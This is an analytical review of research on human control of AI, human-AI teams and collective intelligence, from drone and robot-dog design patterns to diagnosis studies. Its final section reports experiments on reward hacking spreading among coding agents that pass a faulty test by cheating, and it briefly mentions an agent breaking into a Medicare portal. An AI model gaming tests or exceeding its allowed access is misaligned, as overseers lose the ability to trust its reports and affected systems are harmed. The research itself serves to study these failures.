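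"Enabled" is an important part of the definition because people need enough time, information and understanding of the situation. If a self-driving car suddenly hands control to its driver in difficult traffic, the driver gets the blame for a fault in the design. A machine may also carry out a moral decision that a human made earlier, as a guided torpedo does when it hits the target chosen at launch. It is less clear who decided when a naval mine explodes because it recognises the sound of a certain kind of ship, and van Diggelen and colleagues admit that there is no sharp boundary.

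Read literally, the definition would make even a rescue robot's route a moral decision, because choosing which room to search first affects who gets help first. In practice, designers have to judge which effects on human values are serious enough to count, and the definition does not help them with that.

To divide the work, the chapter uses team design patterns, which are reusable solutions to recurring problems in cooperation between people and machines. Two of them are especially relevant, and the chapter illustrates both with a surveillance drone:

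- **The human takes over.** The drone surveys an area by itself at low altitude while a person monitors it. When civilians come into view, the person has to weigh a thorough inspection against the civilians' privacy, and either keeps the drone low or sends it higher.
- **The human decides beforehand.** Before the mission, a person rules that the drone may not fly low over civilians. The drone then applies the rule by itself.

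Someone who takes over during the mission knows the actual circumstances but may have little time to think. Deciding beforehand allows more thought but requires guessing what will happen. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making as many moral decisions as possible in advance and keeping live control for last-minute changes.

Both patterns have a weak point. The first needs a person to keep watching through long periods when nothing happens, and the chapter describes acting as a failsafe as dull and time-consuming. The second depends on the drone's ability to recognise civilians. If it mistakes a family for a group of fighters, it will break the rule even though nobody decided that it should. The authors say that the patterns support human control but cannot guarantee it.

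### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

The case study was an early exploration for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. It concerned a dog-shaped robot with cameras, heat sensors and microphones but no weapons. The researchers gave it the abilities they expected such robots to have in about eight years. In the scenario, an explosion hits a block of flats in the fictional country of Maresland, and nobody knows whether it was an accident or an attack. One team searches for victims while another secretly gathers intelligence on possible attackers. Each team has three soldiers and five robots.

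Eight soldiers experienced the mission in virtual reality while walking on a treadmill. A week later, they returned for a workshop on the values at stake.

The chapter proposes three measures for such studies:

- **Experienced control** is how far people feel in control, according to questionnaires or interviews.
- **Moral ability** is whether they had the expertise, time and awareness to decide well.
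- **Values evaluation** is whether the team's behaviour matched their moral values, which researchers can find out by asking them afterwards.

The study applied these loosely. Van Diggelen and colleagues report the soldiers' remarks on control and awareness but give no scores, and they used the workshop to map the soldiers' values rather than to have the soldiers judge the team's actions.

Some participants said that meaningful human control mattered but should not increase their workload, for instance by making them approve many of the robot's actions. The researchers added a requirement to limit communication and suggested that people could make more decisions beforehand. The soldiers also said they felt less in control when a robot was out of sight and they did not know what it was doing, so the researchers added a requirement to make them more aware of the robot's location and activities.

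These two requirements conflict. In OPED terms, the soldiers wanted more observability, but every additional message from a robot takes up some of their attention. A good display might reduce the conflict, but the designers would still have to decide how much information is enough. Deciding more in advance also has a drawback because, as the soldiers pointed out, a mission seldom goes entirely to plan.

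The workshop produced concrete objections to the robot. Its cameras are about 70 centimetres above the ground, so it may miss victims whom a standing person would see. It cannot arrest anyone, and an enemy who spots it knows that soldiers are near. The participants also doubted that it could move quietly enough for covert work. The researchers therefore considered excluding it from silent missions, which would rule it out for one of the two teams in their scenario.

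Eight people are enough to find a problem such as a camera that is too low, since only one soldier has to notice it, but they are too few to show how common an opinion is among soldiers. The remark about workload was also an opinion, because nobody measured how much approving the robot's actions increased the workload, if at all. The study also cannot show which team design pattern works better, because the researchers had not yet committed to any pattern for the teams and so compared none.

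The choice of participants also limits the study. According to the chapter, an analysis of values typically includes ethicists and representatives of civilians as well as soldiers. Only soldiers took part here, although the robots would search civilians' homes, so the study covers the team but leaves out most of society.

The chapter cites the 2021 paper once, on the uncertainty about whether and when artificial general intelligence will appear. It organises its work by a different framework of analysis, design and evaluation and does not use the paper's three-level design method, so it does not test that method either. Both works recommend that designers consider the wider context and continue their efforts through every phase.

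### Work on the level of society

Comes (2026), in *Sensemaking AI*, reviewed 101 papers on human-centred AI to see how many went beyond individuals and teams. Of these, 66 dealt with an AI system supporting one person, 13 with human–AI teams and 9 with one system serving many people. She found no studies of the wider effects on society when many people work with many AI systems. Explainability was the most common design principle, appearing in 45 papers, while only 14 dealt with control. Explainability, which Peeters and colleagues added to the OPED requirements, has therefore received far more attention in this literature than anything resembling directability.

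Her selection probably exaggerates the gap. She searched for papers on "human-centred AI" that also mentioned decision support, values or principles, and kept those about specific decisions. She deliberately excluded the literature on AI and collective intelligence, where studies of larger groups are most likely to be. She also classified all the papers alone.

Her theoretical objection does not depend on the count. People facing an unclear situation first have to work out together what it means, a process called sensemaking, and their goals change as they do so. In a disaster, for example, an AI system that optimises a goal chosen at the start may keep pursuing it after people's goals have changed. This is a problem for Peeters and colleagues, who tell designers to aim for fairness and sustainability but do not say how a society agrees on what these require. Comes proposes three areas of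 research, none of which she has tested: automation that leaves room for interpretation, control over whole networks rather than single systems, and AI that helps people deliberate about values.

In June 2026 the Dutch standards body NEN published a practical guideline, which TNO helped develop, for public organisations to use in judging whether a profiling algorithm is fair (TNO, *Fair profiling with algorithms?*, 2026). It addresses the sort of question in the society column of the grid, though it is not meant for private banks.

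TNO is also working on the missing measures. According to Engineers Online's *TNO ontwikkelt meetinstrument om verantwoord gedrag van AI te controleren* (2026), it is developing an instrument to show how closely AI systems follow preset values, such as privacy and safety, in practice. If a bank had stated the largest difference in refusal rates it would accept, such an instrument could in principle show whether its loan program stayed within that limit. It could not show whether the limit was right or whether the bank should have been the one to set it.

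Comes's point about changing goals applies here too, because a system can keep following its stated values after people have changed their minds about them. A related TNO programme tries to allow for this. Its four steps, set out in *Developing moral models for AI systems*, are to find out what people value, translate it into specific behaviour, build that behaviour into the system, and keep evaluating and adapting it as values change.

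In the newer programme, TNO also calls meaningful human control essential, but uses the term more loosely than Van Diggelen and colleagues do in the 2023 chapter. TNO envisages a car that could calculate the morally right behaviour in any situation from a built-in model of human values, while people keep the ability to correct it. This moves the human role from making every moral decision towards correcting the machine's. Under the chapter's definition, a machine that works out for itself what is right comes close to making the moral decision. Van Diggelen and colleagues discuss such machines as a controversial option, which could be seen as indirectly under human control if all their values come from people, but they left them out of the case study.

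## What experiments show about groups of humans and AI

C2 is the tenet that improving how members interact helps a system more than improving the members themselves. The oldest evidence Peeters and colleagues cite for the collective-intelligence view is the weight-guessing contest that Galton described in 1907. It involved no AI and hardly any interaction, but its arithmetic helps explain what later experiments found.

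### Galton's ox

Peeters and colleagues describe a famous experiment in which a large group estimated the weight of a cow. They write that no participant got it exactly right, but the average was less than 1% off. Their source, Wallis's *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition* (2014), differs on several points. It describes a prize competition at a cattle show, where entrants paid sixpence to guess what an ox would weigh after slaughter and butchering. One entrant guessed the exact weight. Galton later borrowed the entry cards, 787 of which were usable.

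Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, gave the middle guess as 1,207 pounds and the true weight as 1,198, an error of 0.8%. Wallis went through Galton's papers and found that the middle guess was 1,208 pounds and the true weight 1,197, an error of 0.9%. The mean of all the guesses was 1,197 pounds, exactly the true weight. "Less than 1%" is therefore correct for the middle guess but understates the accuracy of the mean.

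The contest is weak support for C2, because entrants only wrote a number on a card and Galton combined the numbers afterwards. The entrants may also have been unusually good at the task. Perry-Coste (1907), in *Not a Vox Populi, but a Vox Expertorum*, replied to Galton that most of them were probably butchers, farmers and others who judged the weight of cattle for a living. If so, the crowd did well partly because of its members' skill, which matters less according to C2.

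### Why a group can beat its average member and lose to its best

For any set of numerical guesses, the following identity holds:

*squared error of the group's average = average squared error of the members − variance of their guesses*

The variance is the average squared distance of the guesses from their mean, so it measures how much the members disagree. To prove the identity, we write each member's error as the difference between that member's guess and the group average, plus the error of the group average. We then square this sum and average it over all members. The cross term disappears because differences from an average add up to zero.

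Variance is never negative, so the squared error of a group's average can't exceed the average squared error of its members. In Galton's contest, the standard deviation of the guesses was about 61.9 pounds, so the variance was about 3,830. The mean guess had no error, so the members' average squared error was also about 3,830, and averaging their differing guesses removed all of it.

A group can still lose to its best member. Suppose the true value is 100, two people guess 80 and 110, and an AI guesses 101:

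| Member | Guess | Squared error | Squared distance from the group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 80 | 400 | 289 |
| Second person | 110 | 100 | 169 |
| AI | 101 | 1 | 16 |
| Average | 97 | 167 | 158 |

The group's squared error is 167 − 158 = 9. This is much lower than the members' average of 167 but higher than the AI's 1. Galton's crowd didn't beat its best member either, since the winner was also exactly right. Averaging was still useful there because nobody could have picked the winner beforehand. But developers can often measure an AI's accuracy on past cases, so they may know in advance which member to trust.

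The same example can be adjusted to support C2. If the group gives the AI a weight of 90% and each person 5%, its estimate improves to 100.4, with a squared error of 0.16, which is better than any member's. With equal weights, however, a more accurate member can make the group's estimate worse. If the first person guesses 99 instead of 80, the average becomes 103.3 and the squared error rises from 9 to about 11, because no guess is now low enough to offset the 110.

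Good weights are easy to find once the answer is known, but a real group has to choose them beforehand. Over many questions, making members more accurate usually helps the group, unless their errors had been cancelling someone else's. The identity is compatible with both C2 and its opposite.

### How often people and AI do better together

In their review *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) describe groups of people and AI as networks with cognitive, physical and information layers. They argue that people and AI have complementary abilities and can do better together than either can alone.

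In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined how often this happens by pooling 370 results from 106 experiments. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, and all of them measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper distinguishes augmentation, in which people with AI do better than people alone, from human–AI synergy, in which they also do better than AI alone. Its measure, Hedges' g, is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and it is positive when the combination did better.

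| Comparison | Effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, in tasks of choosing between options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, in tasks of creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
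| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. People and AI together did better on creative tasks than on decisions, but only 34 results came from creative tasks, and the gain could be due to chance.

Results differed most according to whether the people or the AI did better alone. In one experiment, people tried to identify fake hotel reviews. They were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 73% of the time. In another experiment with the same set-up, people classified pictures of birds with an AI that was also right 73% of the time. They were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own judgement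 over the AI's.

Part of the pattern may have a simpler explanation, which is that a person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems, so the result tended to stay near the human level. When people already performed better than the AI, any useful advice from it made the combination better than either alone, but when the AI performed better, people lost some of its advantage whenever they wrongly overruled it.

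The relative ability of the members made a large difference, while two closely studied features of the interaction, explanations and displays of the AI's confidence, made no significant difference. This weakens the case for C2. However, the experiments tried little variety in how people and AI worked together. Only three assigned separate parts of the task to people and to AI in advance. Their average effect was positive (+0.22), but the estimate was far too uncertain to show a gain. More experiments with designs like these might give C2 better support.

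The meta-analysis also leaves out tasks that people or AI can't do alone, where combining them can help most. Its standard is slightly too strict, because it compares the combination with the better of two measured scores, and that score is likely to be partly lucky. The AI systems it covers all date from before mid-2023. Since then AI has become better than people at many more tasks, and if the pattern holds, a person who makes the final decision will now more often make the result worse.

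### Doctors and language models

Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, found clear synergy. They used 2,133 written medical cases from an online platform, for which physicians had already entered 40,762 lists of possible diagnoses. They asked five language models from 2023 and 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to rank the five most likely diagnoses for each case. A program then matched different names for the same disease and added up the votes, giving more weight to diagnoses that ranked higher on a list or came from a more accurate source. The researchers set these weights on some of the cases and tested them on the rest, so the weights did not depend on knowing the answers to the test cases.

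Most of the models did better than the average physician, and all five combined outperformed 85% of the physicians. Adding a single physician's list still improved every model, and even the five combined, because physicians and models made different mistakes. Depending on the model, its list lacked the right diagnosis in 34% to 54% of cases, and an individual physician had it in 30% to 38% of those. The models tended to make the same mistakes as each other, so adding another model helped less than its accuracy would suggest.

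This is the best evidence here for C2, since a good rule for combining answers produced a group that did better than any of its members. The members' quality also mattered, as physicians gained most from the best model, which gained less from them than the other models did. Zöller and colleagues regard the improvement as an upper limit on what clinics could expect, because editors had chosen the cases partly for their educational value.

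The physicians and models never worked together, however. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which some physicians did work with a model. Fifty physicians worked through up to six cases each, half with a language model and half with only their usual resources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Access to the model therefore helped the physicians little, if at all, even though the model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

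The contrast with Zöller and colleagues is only suggestive because the cases and scoring differed, but it fits the idea behind C2 that much depends on how the parts are connected. A formula weighted the models' answers according to their record, which the physicians in the trial apparently did not do.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO. This software makes a language model work like a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose tests. Physicians and the system each worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%. Because the cases were simulated, the study could not show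 whether patients would fare better, and a hospital study is planned, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026).

Microsoft compared the system with physicians but not with physicians using the system, so the study does not test synergy:

| Study | AI alone | People alone | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, nearly always with a person making the final decision |
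| Zöller and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes, by pooling answers given separately |
| The 2024 trial | Yes | Yes | Yes, with physicians using a language model |
| Microsoft's study | Yes | Yes | No |

Synergy would be hard to achieve at this level, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose physicians solve the hard cases that the AI gets wrong as often as they solve the others. In 100 cases, only the physician would be right in about 6, and only the AI in about 53. A physician who could overrule the AI would have to find those 6 without wrongly overruling it in more than a few of the 53. The number of cases that only the physician gets right is probably below 6, since cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be hard for people too. Physicians may still be needed for other reasons, such as examining the patient or taking responsibility for the treatment.

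MAI-DxO does support C2 in another way. An earlier version, tested in 2025, improved the results of models from six families, so organising the work better helped whichever model did it. But this interaction happens within an AI system, with no person taking part.

### Do explanations help?

Explainability is one of the four OPED requirements. In *Evaluating XAI* (XAI is short for "explainable AI"), published in 2021, van der Waa, Neerincx and colleagues tested two kinds of explanation. Participants used a decision-support system that advised them on insulin doses for managing diabetes. Some received rule-based explanations, which name the condition behind the advice. Others received example-based explanations, which point to a comparable situation, and a third group received no explanation.

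Rule-based explanations slightly improved people's understanding of the system. Both kinds of explanation seemed to persuade people to follow the advice even when it was wrong, and neither led to better decisions than no explanation. Van der Waa and colleagues think this is because each explanation covered only one decision and left out the underlying reasons for the advice.

The result fits the meta-analysis, in which explanations made no significant difference either. An explanation that makes people trust all advice more helps when the advice is right and hurts when it is wrong. To improve on the AI, people need to distinguish its good advice from its bad advice.

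This is a problem for the requirement as Peeters and colleagues word it, because both kinds of explanation in the diabetes system gave reasons for its advice and so met the requirement. A more useful requirement would be that people accept good advice and reject bad advice more often with the explanation than without it. Designers can measure this by including wrong advice in their tests. Explanations also have uses that neither study examined, such as letting a rejected loan applicant spot a wrong income figure.

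### How cheating spreads among AI agents

Supporters of the collective-intelligence view also hold that the main danger of AI lies in system-level effects. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how one kind of misconduct, getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded, spreads through groups. Vaid ran 17 experiments and fixed the design and predictions of each in advance. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting an agent again for every round it took part in, and about 80% of them ran on a single OpenAI model. None of the groups included a human.

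Each agent had to write a program to pass a set of tests. One test was faulty, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade tricks such as writing code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test expected. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the test, or report the fault.

Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record showed a teammate's cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents who then saw cheats marked as rejected still cheated. They may have taken the rejected code as a working method, since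 it passed the test.

In the largest experiment, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, and each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. He planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in every network and left all the work unmarked. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Part of that gap may be due to the problems themselves, because when a problem leads more agents to cheat, more agents also have cheating neighbours. The smaller experiments, which changed only what the record showed, are better evidence that agents copied each other. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of the agents cheated.

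These results strongly support C1, the advice to study groups. The same model with the same rule behaved well alone but badly in a group, so a developer who tested only single agents would have missed the problem. The results also show how much interaction matters. In one experiment with unmarked work, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing a cheat, but only 12 did when an honest agent had posted a warning in the team chat, and 2 when there were two warnings. Warnings were much less effective once the record had marked the cheat as accepted. In that case, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when the cheat was unmarked.

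But using a different AI model worked even better. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat accepted. A team of such agents would have had little need for warnings, at least on this task.

The experiments don't show that collective dangers are the main ones. Vaid studied one kind of misconduct, on programming problems with a fault built into the test, and planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Correcting the test would have removed the temptation. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal had no bad example from a teammate. It is also unknown what a person on the team would have changed. Someone who noticed the first cheat could have warned the others before it was accepted into the record, but a hurried reviewer who looked only at the test results would have approved it.
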